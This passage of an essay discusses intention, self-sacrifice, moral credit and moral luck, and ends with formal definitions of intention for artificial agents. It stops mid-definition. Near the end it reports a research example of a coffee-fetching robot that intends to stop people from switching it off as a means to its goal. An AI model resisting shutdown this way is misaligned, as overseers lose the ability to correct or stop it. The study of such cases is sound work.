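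Thomson also argued that if an act is impermissible, we ought to be ashamed of wanting someone to do it. Walen (2004) disagrees in *Permissibly Encouraging the Impermissible*. In his story, Ben is seconds away from murdering Ana. Charlie, who doesn't know this, is thinking of murdering Ben. Deborah sees everything and has time to shout only one word. Walen thinks she may shout "Shoot!", although Charlie would be acting impermissibly if he did. McMahan similarly thinks a commander may send a pilot who will bomb a factory only in order to kill the children next door, if the other available pilot would probably miss.

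These claims about Deborah and the commander are plausible, but they make the disagreement much smaller. If everyone else may hope that Charlie shoots, and may even urge him to, then calling his act impermissible seems to add little to the claim, which Thomson also makes, that he will be to blame for it.

A better reply appeals to the nature of acts. Some acts are wrong partly because of what the agent is trying to do, and without that aim they would be different acts. Someone who gives a stranger wrong directions by mistake has not deceived her in the sense that people object to. Holton lists many verbs for such acts, including "defraud", "cheat", "steal" and "murder". His rough test is whether "unintentionally" makes sense in front of the verb, as it does with "kill" but not with "murder". He concludes that Thomson and Scanlon are wrong to suppose that the intention can always change while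 the act stays the same.

Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, describes a man who tells your friends, in front of you, that judges threw you out of a talent contest in the first round. It is true, and you would have admitted it if asked, but he says it purely to humiliate you. Scanlon could say that the real wrong is taking advantage of someone's vulnerability, or that the remark shows the man to be a bully who will do worse. Lillehammer thinks that "he did it to humiliate you" already fully explains why the remark is wrong, and he seems to be right.

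Even so, Holton expects intentions to matter little in the disputed cases about war and euthanasia, where people have no settled word like "cheating". If he is right, Thomson and Scanlon were wrong to generalize but may still be right about the pilot.

A third reply concerns what people will do next. Like Bratman, Walen treats an intention as a plan. Two doctors might give a dying patient the same dose of morphine, one to relieve his pain and the other to kill him. If the patient survives and is comfortable, only the second doctor has to decide what to do next. This is a good reason to care which doctor is on duty, but Scanlon already accepts this reason, because it treats the intention as *evidence* about later acts.

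### The same act for different reasons

The soldier and the man in Despair fit Thomson's argument well. Suppose each had time to ask whether he may cover the grenade. The facts are the same for both, and the squad needs the same thing from each, so it would be strange to tell one that he may and the other that he may not.

A man in such distress may not really be able to consent to his own death. This doubt is serious, but it concerns his capacity to decide, so it would apply equally to a man in the same state who was thinking only of his friends.

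McMahan's view doesn't clearly forbid what the man in Despair does either, because McMahan says only that people must not act for wrongful reasons. The terror bomber's reason is plainly wrongful, since he wants to kill children who have done nothing to him. The man in Despair wants his own life to end. Aquinas would call that aim wrongful, but someone who sees it as a misfortune, and a reason for others to help, can accept McMahan's view of intention and still think the man acted permissibly. So even people who think intention matters need a further argument about suicide to treat the two men differently.

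If self-sacrifice, like cheating, by definition involves a certain aim, then the two men do different kinds of things. But this difference does not show that the agent's aim decides permissibility. Humiliation is wrong because of what it does to the person humiliated, and the man in Despair does nothing of that kind to his squad.

The two men do have different plans. If the grenade failed to explode, the man in Despair would still be in danger and would need someone to stay with him. Anyone who knew about his state of mind should take this into account. It affects what his friends should do before and after the grenade lands, but not whether covering the grenade was permissible.

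Holton gives one good reason for people to examine their motives all the same, which is that temptation corrupts judgment. Dieters do worse if they reconsider their reasons whenever food is in front of them, and he thinks officials who reopened the question of torture in 2002 deceived themselves in a similar way. Despair can distort judgment too. Someone who has been wishing for death may overestimate how badly others need him to take a fatal risk, or overlook a safer way to help them. He would do well to ask himself why the risk appeals to him, and to talk to somebody. His motive is a reason to distrust his belief that the rescue is necessary, though it wouldn't make a necessary rescue wrong.

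### Moral worth

Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) contains the standard example of a right act that earns no credit. A shopkeeper charges everyone the same fair price, even customers who are too inexperienced to notice if he cheated them. He does this because a good reputation is good for business. His customers have no complaint, but in Kant's terms his act has no moral worth, because it accords with duty but is not done *from* duty.

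Kant says that people who help others because they are kind and enjoy making them happy deserve encouragement, but that their acts have no true moral worth. They are doing what they feel like doing, and he thought it was only luck that their feelings agreed with duty.

If the soldier deserves credit only for acting from duty, he may deserve none, because he may have covered the grenade out of love for his friends, without a thought about morality. And if, as most people think, he had no duty to cover it, he could have acted from duty only by mistakenly believing he had one. It would be perverse to give him credit only if he made that mistake.

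The contemporary philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Julia Markovits avoid this problem. They hold that a person deserves credit for acting on the reasons that make the act right, whether or not he thinks of them as moral reasons. Arpaly's best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing it is wrong not to turn him in. Huck has absorbed a terrible theory of morality, but he has come to see Jim as a person, and that is why he helps him. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves credit for this, whereas Kant would have to say that he merely followed his feelings.

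Covering the grenade is good because the others will live. The soldier does it for that reason, so he gets full credit. The captive in Poison also gets full credit, since she acts to keep her comrades safe, even if she intends to die and the soldier doesn't. The man in Despair did not act for the squad, so he gets no credit for saving it. Most people would agree with these judgments, which don't depend on whether anyone's death was a means or a side effect.

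The two accounts differ about how much credit someone deserves. Arpaly thinks this depends partly on how deeply the person cares, and a good sign of that is how much it would have taken to stop them. Markovits is less interested in what the person would have done in other circumstances. She imagines a fanatical dog-lover who risks his life to rescue strangers, though he would have left them if his dog had needed him. He still rescued them for the right reason, and Markovits does not think his strange priorities make the rescue less creditable.

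Markovits seems to be right about the rescue, and Arpaly about the man. He did something splendid, but we would hesitate to rely on him. Similarly, the soldier might have run if his brother had been shouting for help in the next trench, and few people would think less of his act because of that.

### Rescuers who also want fame

Suppose the man in Firefighter goes in partly because he wants his picture in the newspaper. The child is in danger, he is willing to take the risk, and nobody else can reach her in time. He may certainly go in. Even McMahan's rule doesn't forbid it, since wanting to be in the newspaper isn't wrongful.

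How much credit he deserves depends on whether he would have acted without the prospect of praise. If he would have gone in anyway and merely enjoys the thought of being praised, he deserves as much credit as anyone else. Most people enjoy praise, and it would be strange to give them less credit for that. If he would have gone in only with cameras outside, and just as quickly for a valuable painting, then he was not motivated by the child's life, and he is like the shopkeeper, though much braver.

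The difficult case is a man who needed both motives. Neither the child nor the cameras alone would have got him through the door. On Markovits's account, he acts partly for the reason that makes the rescue right, so he seems to deserve part of the credit. On Arpaly's, he cares about the child, but less than someone who needed no encouragement. Both answers seem reasonable, though probably no one, including the man himself, could say exactly how much credit he deserves.

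Despair, like vanity, can be mixed with love for one's friends. A soldier who no longer cares about his own life, but would have taken cover if the others had been safe, deserves credit for acting for their sake. His unhappiness, unlike vanity, is not even a small fault.

### Going beyond duty

In "Saints and Heroes" (1958), Urmson argued against sorting all acts into duties, forbidden acts, and acts that are permissible but morally indifferent. The soldier's act is none of these. Urmson thought duties should be manageable for ordinary people, simple enough to state as rules, and something people can demand of each other. If a rule required soldiers to fall on grenades, most soldiers would break it, and they might then take the other rules less seriously.

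These reasons are about what others can demand, so they don't depend on why someone acts. Nobody could have demanded that the man in Despair cover the grenade, even though he no longer valued his life. It would be monstrous for an officer to order him onto it because he "wouldn't mind." In that sense, the man went as far beyond duty as the soldier did. But some philosophers include motive in the definition of a supererogatory act. David Heyd, for example, requires that it be done voluntarily for someone else's good, which excludes what the man in Despair did. The choice between these definitions may not matter much, as long as nobody credits the man with altruism merely because he did more than anyone could ask.

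Swimmer raises the different question of whether the woman went beyond her duty without knowing it. She thought that saving the boy's life would take only a short, easy swim, and almost everyone would say that she had a duty to do that. In fact she died, and nobody has a duty to give up her life for a stranger.

McMahan distinguishes permissibility relative to the facts from permissibility relative to the agent's evidence. Given the facts, including the current, she did more than anyone could have required, but given her evidence, she did what she should have done, and people on the beach could fairly have told her to hurry. Urmson's test supports the second answer, because people can make demands of each other only on the basis of what they can know. It also seems more natural to say that she did her duty, with terrible consequences for her, than that she performed a heroic act by accident.

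Her credit depends on what she thought she was doing. She saved the boy because he was drowning, so she acted for the right reason, and she showed kindness and good sense. But she had no occasion to show that she would have gone in if she had known about the current, though she might well have. A man who is terrified of water might wade in up to his waist to reach the same boy, convinced that he himself will drown. The bystanders can see that he is safe, so he only does his duty, but he deserves much more credit than most people who do theirs.

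### Dying for a stranger

In *A Puzzle about Self-Sacrificing Altruism*, Smilansky (2021) argues that people who give up their lives to save one stranger are probably making a mistake. He considers only acts that are voluntary, intentional and beyond duty. His rescuers have good lives that they want to keep, and they act at least partly because they think the act is right. They need not intend to die or be sure that they will, because he also counts knowingly taking a great risk, even if the rescuer survives.

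Smilansky starts with a case in which three decent young people die to save a bully who is hateful but no longer dangerous. It seems clear that they made a mistake, because he was not worth the sacrifice. Now suppose that someone dies to save an ordinary person. Smilansky says that this act makes her a person of rare moral worth. She has therefore made the same kind of mistake, because the world has lost a hero in exchange for someone ordinary, and the exchange looks worse the more we admire her.

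Smilansky accepts an even stranger consequence, that a woman who once risked her life to save a drowning child should be especially careful not to do it again, because she is already a hero. In defense of this, he imagines we know that either a heroic rescuer or the ordinary person he tried to save has drowned, but not which. He thinks we would hope that the rescuer had lived. Perhaps we would, but that doesn't show what the rescuer should have done. Smilansky himself says that hoping a billionaire won't win the lottery doesn't make it permissible to rig it.

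Smilansky's argument depends on the conditions he sets. One of his examples is a person who jumps in front of a running horse to save a child. Suppose the person trips instead, and the horse hits him and misses the child. He did nothing voluntary, so he gained no moral worth, and one ordinary life is lost instead of another. By Smilansky's measure, it is therefore better to trip in front of the horse than to jump.

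Dropping the condition that the act is intentional has a similar effect. The woman in Swimmer didn't knowingly take a great risk, so she didn't become a hero in Smilansky's sense, and her death was a fair exchange. But a woman who knew about the current and went in anyway would have made a mistake. It is very hard to believe that courage could count against a rescue.

Smilansky's condition about motives has an implication at least as odd as telling Thomson's pilot to examine his intentions. If a man on the shore of a rough sea asks whether he should try to save a stranger, on Smilansky's view we should apparently answer, "That depends. If you would be doing it for her sake, you had better not, because you would become too valuable to lose. If you only want to be on television, the objection doesn't apply."

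Smilansky could reply that he is assessing results, not offering advice, and he does distinguish what makes an act right from how people should decide. He also uses the word "mistaken" rather than "forbidden". But the deeper problem seems to be that he takes the hero's moral worth, which is a reason to admire her for what she did, and turns it into a reason against doing it. A simpler explanation of the bully case could be that people below some minimum of decency are not worth dying for and everyone above it is. Smilansky considers this and objects that it ignores the special loss of the hero, but whether that loss should count is the point in dispute.

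### What the word "self-sacrifice" keeps track of

Holton's test with "unintentionally" suggests why people hesitate to say that the man in Despair sacrificed himself. "He unintentionally sacrificed himself for his squad" sounds wrong, much as "he unintentionally cheated" does. To sacrifice himself, a person must aim to help the squad, or at least to serve something other than himself. He need not aim to die, so the description fits the soldier but not the man in Despair.

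The same aim roughly determines how much credit the two men deserve. A person might therefore agree with Thomson and Scanlon that both men acted permissibly, and still have good reason to say that only one of them sacrificed himself. "Sacrifice" would describe his reasons and what he was willing to lose for them.

The match is not exact, because someone can sacrifice himself for a cause that isn't worth it. A man may cover a grenade to save his stamp collection, and a fanatic may sacrifice himself for something evil. Both accept a great loss for the sake of something else, but neither is responding to a reason that makes the act right, so neither deserves the credit that the soldier does.

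## Luck: deaths nobody expected and sacrifices that cost nothing

If a person's credit depends on what he was trying to do and why, the man in Dud should get as much credit as the soldier who died. He covered a grenade he thought was live, for the same reason as the soldier, and survived only because of a manufacturing defect. But regiments put up memorials to the dead, while the man in Dud would probably get a few drinks and some teasing.

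This seems unfair because most people accept some version of what philosophers call the control principle. Under it, we may judge people morally only to the extent that they controlled what we judge them for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), it follows that two people deserve the same judgment if they differ only in ways that neither could control. We apply the principle in small matters, as when a woman steps on your toe and you stop blaming her once you learn that somebody pushed her.

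In 1976 the philosopher Bernard Williams published "Moral Luck", and Thomas Nagel published a reply under the same title. They argued that ordinary moral judgments routinely break the control principle. If two people drive equally recklessly and only one hits and kills a pedestrian, we blame that driver much more, though neither driver controlled who was crossing the road.

Nagel, in *Moral Luck* (1979), distinguishes four kinds of luck, all of which can affect a rescuer. Outcome luck is luck in how an act turns out. In Nagel's example, a rescuer may save someone from a burning building or drop him from a twelfth-storey window while trying. Circumstantial luck is luck in what a person has to face. Two soldiers may be equally ready to cover a grenade, although only one of them ever sees one land. Constitutive luck is luck in what a person is like, such as being born with steady nerves. Causal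 luck is luck in the earlier events that make people act as they do. If a firefighter's upbringing and training settled in advance that he would enter a burning house, it is hard to see how going in was up to him, which is the problem of free will. Some philosophers think causal luck adds nothing to the circumstantial and constitutive kinds.

Nagel rejects the obvious response that the control principle must be false because it conflicts with so many judgments. He points out that when we notice a new way in which something was beyond a person's control, we do feel inclined to withdraw our judgment of him. But if we keep going, we have to set aside the results of people's actions, then their situations, and then their characters, until almost nothing remains to judge. Nagel thought the problem might have no solution.

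Williams was more interested in how people feel about what they have done. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel something that a bystander does not, and we would think badly of him if he didn't. Williams called this feeling agent-regret. He also described a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family for his art and whose choice is justified only if he turns out to paint well. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, Williams concludes from such cases that either moral value sometimes depends on luck or it is not the supreme kind of value. He later chose the second answer and accepted that morality in Kant's sense excludes luck.

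### The soldier and the man who got up again

The soldier and the man in Dud differ only in outcome luck, so comparing them is a good way to test whether such luck affects how much credit they deserve. There is a short argument that they deserve equal credit.

1. How much credit a person deserves depends only on what was under his control.
2. The two men had the same beliefs and the same aim, and they made and carried out the same choice.
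3. They differ only in whether the grenade worked, which neither of them controlled.
4. So they deserve equal credit.

On the other side, only the soldier gave his life, because giving something requires parting with it. Suppose a man offers a stranger his kidney, but just before the operation the surgeons find that the patient no longer needs it. The man is as generous as any donor, but he still has both kidneys and has not given one. The soldier lost the rest of his life, and his friends are alive because of him. Neither is true of the man in Dud, so a town would not be wrong to leave him off a list of those who gave their lives in a war.

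Both arguments seem right, and the philosopher Michael Zimmerman found a way to accept most of each. He separates the *scope* of a person's responsibility (what they are responsible for) from its *degree* (how responsible they are). *A Modal Solution to the Problem of Moral Luck* gives an example. Two people shoot at a target, knowing that two young girls are playing nearby. One of the girls comes out of the bushes and a shot kills her. Only the person who fired it is to blame for a death, so the scope of their blame differs, but the two are equally blameworthy because they took the same risk.

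The soldier likewise deserves credit for covering the grenade and for saving his squad, while the man in Dud deserves credit only for covering it. But neither deserves more credit than the other, because the amount depends on what each man did with the choice he had, not on whether he died. Someone who thinks, like Overvold, that self-sacrifice requires a real loss can therefore say that the man in Dud offered his life but did not give it, without thinking any less of him.

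Official practice partly fits this view. Kyle Carpenter, the Marine who survived a grenade in Afghanistan in 2010, lost an eye and most of his teeth, and the United States gave him the Medal of Honor, the same medal it had given Milton Olive after his death. Matthew Croucher, a British Royal Marine, set off a tripwire grenade in Afghanistan in 2008. He lay back on it with his pack between it and his body, and came away with little worse than a nosebleed. He received the George Cross, which ranks with Britain's highest award for bravery in battle. The people who award these medals evidently don't require a death, or even a serious injury. But both grenades exploded, and both men protected others from the blast. It is less clear whether a committee would give the same medals to someone who covered a dud.

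Zimmerman extends his idea to circumstantial luck, where it becomes much harder to believe. Suppose an accountant would have covered a grenade if one had landed near him. There is nothing he deserves credit for, but Zimmerman thinks he deserves as much credit as the soldier, because he would have done the same. Zimmerman accepts that this makes all of us praiseworthy and blameworthy in ways we have never imagined.

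Critics reply that nobody can be responsible without being responsible for something, and that there is often no fact about what a person would freely have done. The second objection seems especially strong here, since some brave men freeze when a grenade lands and some quiet ones don't, and they can't tell beforehand which they will do. But we can accept what Zimmerman implies about Dud without accepting this part of his view, because the man in that case did cover the grenade and we don't have to guess what he would have done.

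Philip Swenson has tried to show that circumstantial luck is at least fair. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice sees a drowning child on a walk and saves him, while Claire takes a similar walk and meets nobody. Suppose Alice had a 90% chance of rescuing the child, and would deserve 10 units of praise if she rescued him and 90 units of blame if she didn't. Before she acted, her expected score was 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, the same as Claire's, so she had no unfair advantage.

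This works only because Alice would have deserved so much blame for not rescuing the child. Since the soldier would have deserved no blame for taking cover, Swenson's method has the strange implication that a grenade landing at his feet gives him a chance to earn moral credit without risking blame.

### One fire and twenty

The man in Firefighter and the woman in Swimmer both saved a child and died, but they knew very different things when they started. In *The Case Against Moral Luck*, the legal philosophers Enoch and Marmor hold that people are morally responsible for a consequence only to the extent that they could have foreseen it. A drunk driver who hits a pedestrian is responsible for her death because that is the kind of thing that happens when people drive drunk, while a careful driver who hits someone who steps out unexpectedly is not responsible.

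The same test distinguishes the two rescuers. The firefighter knew that people who go into burning houses sometimes die there, so it is natural to say that he gave his life. The swimmer is more like the careful driver, so it seems truer to say that she lost her life.

One might object that the firefighter never accepted his death either, only a one-in-ten chance of it. If somebody had asked him at the door whether he was willing to die for this child, he might have said that he didn't know and expected to be fine.

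But taking a risk does involve accepting a possible loss. Enoch and Marmor discuss an investor who makes a sound decision and loses her money anyway. Nobody should criticize her, but she has no right to get the money back, because she accepted the possibility of losing it. The firefighter likewise accepted that he might die as a result of a risk worth taking. This does count as acceptance, though he accepted much less than the soldier did.

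We can estimate roughly how much less by multiplying what each person might lose by the chance of losing it. Suppose each would otherwise have lived another forty years, and that the soldier put his chance of dying at 95%, while the swimmer would have put hers at one in a hundred thousand.

| Case | Chance of death, as the person saw it | Expected loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier | 95% | 38 years | 40 years |
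| Dud | 95% | 38 years | None |
| Firefighter | 10% | 4 years | 40 years |
| Swimmer | 0.001% | About 3½ hours | 40 years |

The man in Dud was ready to lose nearly everything but lost nothing. The swimmer's expected loss was only a few hours, yet she lost everything. Anyone who judges them by their actual losses, shown in the last column, will rank her above him. If credit depends on what people control, expected loss is a better guide, though a crude one, because it ignores how frightened they were and why they acted.

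Now suppose the firefighter goes into twenty such houses over his career, with a one-in-ten chance of dying each time. If the risks are independent, his chance of surviving all twenty fires is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so he has about an 88% chance of dying in one of them. His cumulative chance of death passes 50% at the seventh fire.

At each door he can honestly say he expects to come out. But if he decides at the start of his career to go into all twenty houses, he can't honestly say he expects to survive them all. This is a difficulty for the foresight account, on which people sacrifice themselves only if they expect to die. A man who made one decision about all twenty fires would meet that condition, while a man who decided about each one separately would not, even though both went into the same houses at the same risk.

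Accepting death is more plausibly a matter of degree. The man who goes into twenty houses accepts some risk of death each time, and by the end he has accepted nearly as much as the soldier. This also explains why driving a neighbor to the hospital hardly counts as accepting death. If each drive carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, someone would have to make about two million drives to run an 88% risk.

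About one firefighter in eight would survive all twenty fires. If he came out unhurt, he gave up only his time, and he may feel embarrassed when people call him a hero at the funeral of a firefighter who died. But he took the same risk as those who died, and for the same reason.

### Whether the outcome changes what people deserve

So far the argument has relied on the control principle, which Nagel and Williams questioned. Enoch and Marmor defend it without trying to prove it. They think it is plausible enough that we should give it up only for very strong reasons, and that nobody has supplied such reasons.

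Enoch and Marmor's main example is two drunk drivers, Arnold and Brian, who both run a red light. Only Brian kills a pedestrian. What Brian did was clearly worse in one sense, but Enoch and Marmor point out that an earthquake is also worse if it kills more people, and nobody is to blame for an earthquake. Brian also committed a killing and Arnold didn't, but a description can fit what someone did without his being responsible for it under that description. If Brian's victim had been about to discover a cure for AIDS, Brian would in a sense have prevented the cure, but we wouldn't hold him morally responsible for millions of deaths.

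Enoch and Marmor then separate how blameworthy people are from how others should react to them. There may be good reasons to punish Brian more that have nothing to do with what he deserves, such as deterrence, or because an accident is some evidence of worse driving. They treat praise the same way. Debbie risks her life to save a drowning child, and Edward would have done exactly the same if he had been on the beach that morning. They are equally praiseworthy, but people should celebrate Debbie because they can tell her story to others as an example. It would be childish of Edward to resent this because she had the chance to help and he didn't.

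This explains the memorials well. When a regiment honors the dead soldier, it also comforts his parents and gives his friends a place to visit. The man in Dud survived and can see his parents himself, so the lack of a memorial to him need not mean that he deserved less.

Enoch and Marmor are less convincing about agent-regret. They imagine that a hundred people will die unless you pull the right one of two identical handles. You guess wrong, and they die. Enoch and Marmor think it would be irrational to reproach yourself, and suggest that people feel agent-regret in ordinary cases partly because they can't be certain they weren't at fault. But suppose a firefighter has time to search only one of two bedrooms, and the child is in the other one. He may know perfectly well that it was a guess and still feel dreadful for years, and his friends would hardly call him irrational. But they wouldn't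 blame him either, so his regret is no evidence for moral luck.

The philosopher Hartman takes the opposite side in *Accepting Moral Luck*. He thinks luck can partly determine how much praise or blame a person deserves. He accepts that he can't show this just by repeating that the driver who kills somebody seems worse, so he compares three assassins. Sneezy would have taken the shot, but a sneezing fit prevents her. Off-Target shoots, but a bird blocks the bullet. Bullseye shoots and kills her victim.

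Many philosophers who reject outcome luck still think that Off-Target is more to blame than Sneezy, because only Off-Target tried to kill someone. But the two differ only by luck, and Hartman argues that Off-Target and Bullseye are alike in much the same ways. The members of each pair had almost the same thoughts and plans, and what happened depended on what they freely chose. So if a sneeze can affect how much someone is to blame, a bird probably can too.

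Hartman's conclusion covers praise, but his cases are all about blame. A version about praise might have three soldiers who each decide to cover a grenade. One gets a cramp and can't move, one covers a dud, and one covers a live grenade and dies. If the man who covered the dud deserves more credit than the man with the cramp, then by Hartman's reasoning the man who died deserves even more.

Hartman foresees the reply that Off-Target and Bullseye freely did the same thing while Sneezy did not, and he asks for a reason to think this matters. There seems to be one in the soldiers' case. Deciding to cover a grenade is much easier than doing it, and many people who had decided to would stop short. The man with the cramp never had to do the hard part. The man in Dud did all of it, and the third soldier differed from him only in that his grenade exploded. This reply may not work for the assassins,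 but it does give a principled reason to draw the line between the soldiers at the jump.

Another of Hartman's arguments, against views like Zimmerman's, supports praising the man in Dud. Charles has never gambled recklessly, but he would have gambled away his family's savings at a casino if he had lost his job. His wife somehow finds this out and blames him. Charles would be bewildered, because he has done nothing and thinks such gambling is wrong. Hartman takes this as evidence that Charles isn't blameworthy. The accountant would be just as bewildered to be thanked for covering an imaginary grenade, but the man in Dud would understand at once why his friends were thanking him.

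Hartman also explains why the two drivers can seem equally bad. Following the philosopher John Greco, he says that they are equally bad *people*, although one has a worse record. He and Zimmerman could therefore agree that the soldier is responsible for more than the man in Dud but is no better a person. They would still disagree about whether being responsible for more means that he deserves more praise.

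An argument by Matt Talbert, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts against Hartman here. Imagine that two soldiers throw themselves on the same grenade. In one version, either body would have been enough to stop the blast, and in another it took both. Philosophers with different theories of causation disagree about which version has each man contributing more to saving the squad. But nobody needs a theory of causation to decide how much praise the two men deserve. That suggests that the praise they deserve doesn't depend on how much they contributed, and if it doesn't, it is hard to see how it could depend on the outcome.

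### Judging one outcome or two

Nagel's problem depends on what people ordinarily judge, and psychologists have tested this. In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) wrote stories that independently varied what a person wanted, what she believed would happen and what did happen. In one, Jenny is welding metal that her partner is holding. She either wants to burn his hand or doesn't, either thinks that she will or doesn't, and either burns it or doesn't. There were eight such situations with eight versions each, making 64 stories. Visitors to a website each read one story from each situation and rated how wrong the behavior was or how much blame the person deserved. In a second experiment, other people rated how permissible the behavior was or how much punishment it deserved. Each question went to 160 people.

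The table gives the share of the variation in average ratings that each factor explained.

| Question | What the person believed | What the person wanted | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

So the outcome hardly affected what people thought Jenny was allowed to do, but it substantially affected how much they blamed her. In a third experiment, Cushman found that when Jenny failed to burn her partner but he then burned himself on another piece of metal, people blamed her *less* than when nobody got hurt. Cushman suggests that people judge an act by what the person had in mind, but also look at any harm and ask who caused it. On this account, people blame Jenny less because somebody else caused the harm.

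Cushman's participants never saw the same story with both endings. Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck*, suspected that this affected their judgments. In their story, a mother leaves her two-year-old son beside a filling bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. In one version he drowns, and in the other she finds him still standing where she left him. Among 196 people who each read one version, those who read about the drowning blamed the mother more and wanted much more punishment for her. But of 95 other people who read both versions, 87% gave the two mothers the same rating for blame and 89% did for wrongness, though only 64% did for punishment.

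Kneer and Machery also asked 89 people directly whether the two mothers were equally blameworthy, and 87% agreed, but only 52% agreed that they deserved equal punishment. The pattern was similar in a story about a toymaker who uses paint without testing it for lead. Of 320 people who read both endings, 83% blamed him equally whether or not children died, while 55% gave him equal punishment. These results fit Enoch and Marmor's distinction rather well, since many people seem willing to punish two people differently without thinking one is more to blame.

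Hindsight seems to explain why the results differ. In another of Kneer and Machery's experiments, 566 people each read one version of the bath story and estimated how likely an accident had been. The average estimate was 59% among those who knew that the boy had drowned and 47% among the rest. The two groups did not differ reliably in their views of what the mother had known or believed, but those who read about the drowning were more inclined to say that she *should* have expected an accident, and so thought her more negligent. People who read both versions can see that the risk was the same. Nobes (2023) likewise concludes that a bad outcome increases blame for accidents mainly because it makes people seem more negligent, although it also has a direct effect on punishment.

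Kneer and Machery conclude that for most people the puzzle about outcome luck doesn't arise. That may be a little strong. People who read two nearly identical stories may guess that they are supposed to judge both the same way, and in ordinary life, as Kneer and Machery say, we nearly always see only one ending. But to decide what the two mothers deserve, it seems better to ask people who know that both took the same risk.

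Hindsight may well distort judgments about rescues too. Someone who reads that a woman drowned while saving a boy will probably imagine a dangerous sea and give her credit for accepting a risk she knew nothing about. Someone who hears that a grenade was a dud may feel that covering it was never very dangerous. *Mental states* (Kupfer, 2026) describes a similar habit, "backwards inference", in which people work out what someone was thinking from what happened next.

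In a review of research on praise, which was scarce until recently, Anderson, Crockett and Pizarro (2020) report that the size of an outcome affects blame more than praise. *New Empirical Study on Standing to Praise* (2026) describes a growing view that people use praise to build relationships and to show what they value. If that is right, people have nearly as much reason to praise a failed rescue as a successful one, and the man in Dud may get real praise as well as drinks and teasing. But Cushman asked only about harms, as did Kneer and Machery, so their figures don't measure how much people would praise someone who covered a dud or failed to reach a child.

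## Testing for intention in an artificial agent

Much of the argument about the soldier depends on what he was trying to do, which nobody can observe directly. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) quotes an English judge who told a jury that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off" and see what he intended.

An artificial agent is a software system or robot that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, whether or not it is conscious. Unlike the jury, its designer can sometimes directly inspect how much the agent values each outcome and what it expects each action to cause. But goals and expectations are not the same as intentions. Most people would love to win a million dollars, but few intend to, because they know it is out of reach. To infer an agent's intentions from its goals and expectations, the designer needs a definition precise enough for a computer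 to apply.

Asking an agent what it intends means relying on it to report its internal states honestly, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) point out in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*. Watching a single action isn't enough to identify the agent's intention either. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars must each hit either a dog or a person. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs.

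Computer scientists have not agreed on a definition of intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports that the people who wrote a well-known textbook called the attempt to define it formally "the road to hell". Many older programs, some inspired by Bratman, stored the agent's intentions as a separate list. This does not help with a system that learned its behavior from data, because nobody wrote such a list for it.

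### Guaranteeing the outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a test that needs only the agent's goals and its beliefs about what causes what. By this test, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed under it.

In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. If something else were going to destroy the car, he would still want to light the fire, so he does not intend to destroy it.

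This is close to what Anscombe and Duff asked about people. The formal version builds on *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), where Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hold, roughly, that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome.

Suppose two robots each value five people's lives at 10 apiece and their own destruction at −20. They value nothing else, and each takes whichever action has the higher total value.

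The first robot, Shield, is standing near a bomb. If it covers the bomb, the blast will destroy it and the five people will live, for a total of 50 − 20 = 30. If it stands aside, they will die and it will survive, for a total of 0. So it covers the bomb.

The second robot, Signal, works in a factory where five people are stuck in a machine that is about to crush them. The machine stops only when an alarm goes off, and the only working alarm is the one that sounds when Signal shuts down permanently. Shutting down is worth 30 to Signal and staying on is worth 0, so it shuts down.

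Both robots chose an action worth 30. The table gives the value of the other action once we guarantee something under it.

| What we guarantee | Shield stands aside | Signal stays on |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The people live | 50 | 50 |
| The robot's own destruction or shutdown | −20 | 30 |

If the rescue is guaranteed, the other action becomes better than the one each robot chose, so both robots intend the rescue. If Shield's destruction is guaranteed, standing aside becomes much worse, because Shield is lost and the people still die. Shield therefore does not intend to be destroyed, which puts it in the soldier's position. Guaranteeing Signal's shutdown also brings the alarm and the rescue. The total is again 30, as good as before, so Signal does intend to shut down and is in the captive's position.

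We can also build a robot like the man in Despair, which values its own destruction at 20 and other people's lives at 0. It covers the bomb, and to an observer it does exactly what Shield did. If the others are guaranteed to be saved whatever the robot does, standing aside is still worth 0 to it. If its own destruction is guaranteed instead, standing aside is worth 20, the same as covering the bomb. The robot therefore intends to be destroyed and does not intend to save anyone.

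Ward and colleagues apply the test to a robot that fetches coffee. The robot intends to get the beans and run the machine, and it also intends to stop anyone from switching it off before the coffee is ready. Nobody gave it the goal of staying on, but it intends to stay on as a means to getting the coffee, just as Signal intends to shut down as a means to something else.

### The full definition

The simple test fails when an agent has several reasons. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and she would keep the money if giving achieved only one of these. So guaranteeing any one of them does not make keeping the money as good as giving it away. Ward and colleagues solve this by letting an outcome belong to a set of outcomes that pass the test together.

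That test is too permissive. Alice's gift also signs her up for a newsletter, and the set still passes if we add the newsletter to it. So they require the set to be minimal, meaning that no smaller set inside it would pass.

The definition of intention also has to account for chance. For example, a spy might send signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield. If a submarine never receives the signal but wanders in by chance, the spy wanted this but did not intentionally cause it. A setting is one way that things outside the agent's control might turn out, and the definition has to specify the settings in which the agent brings the outcome about.

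In the full definition, π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. The agent intentionally causes an outcome *o* in a setting *e* if there is a set of outcomes *Y* that includes *o*, and for each outcome in *Y* a set of settings (including *e* in the case of *o*), such that

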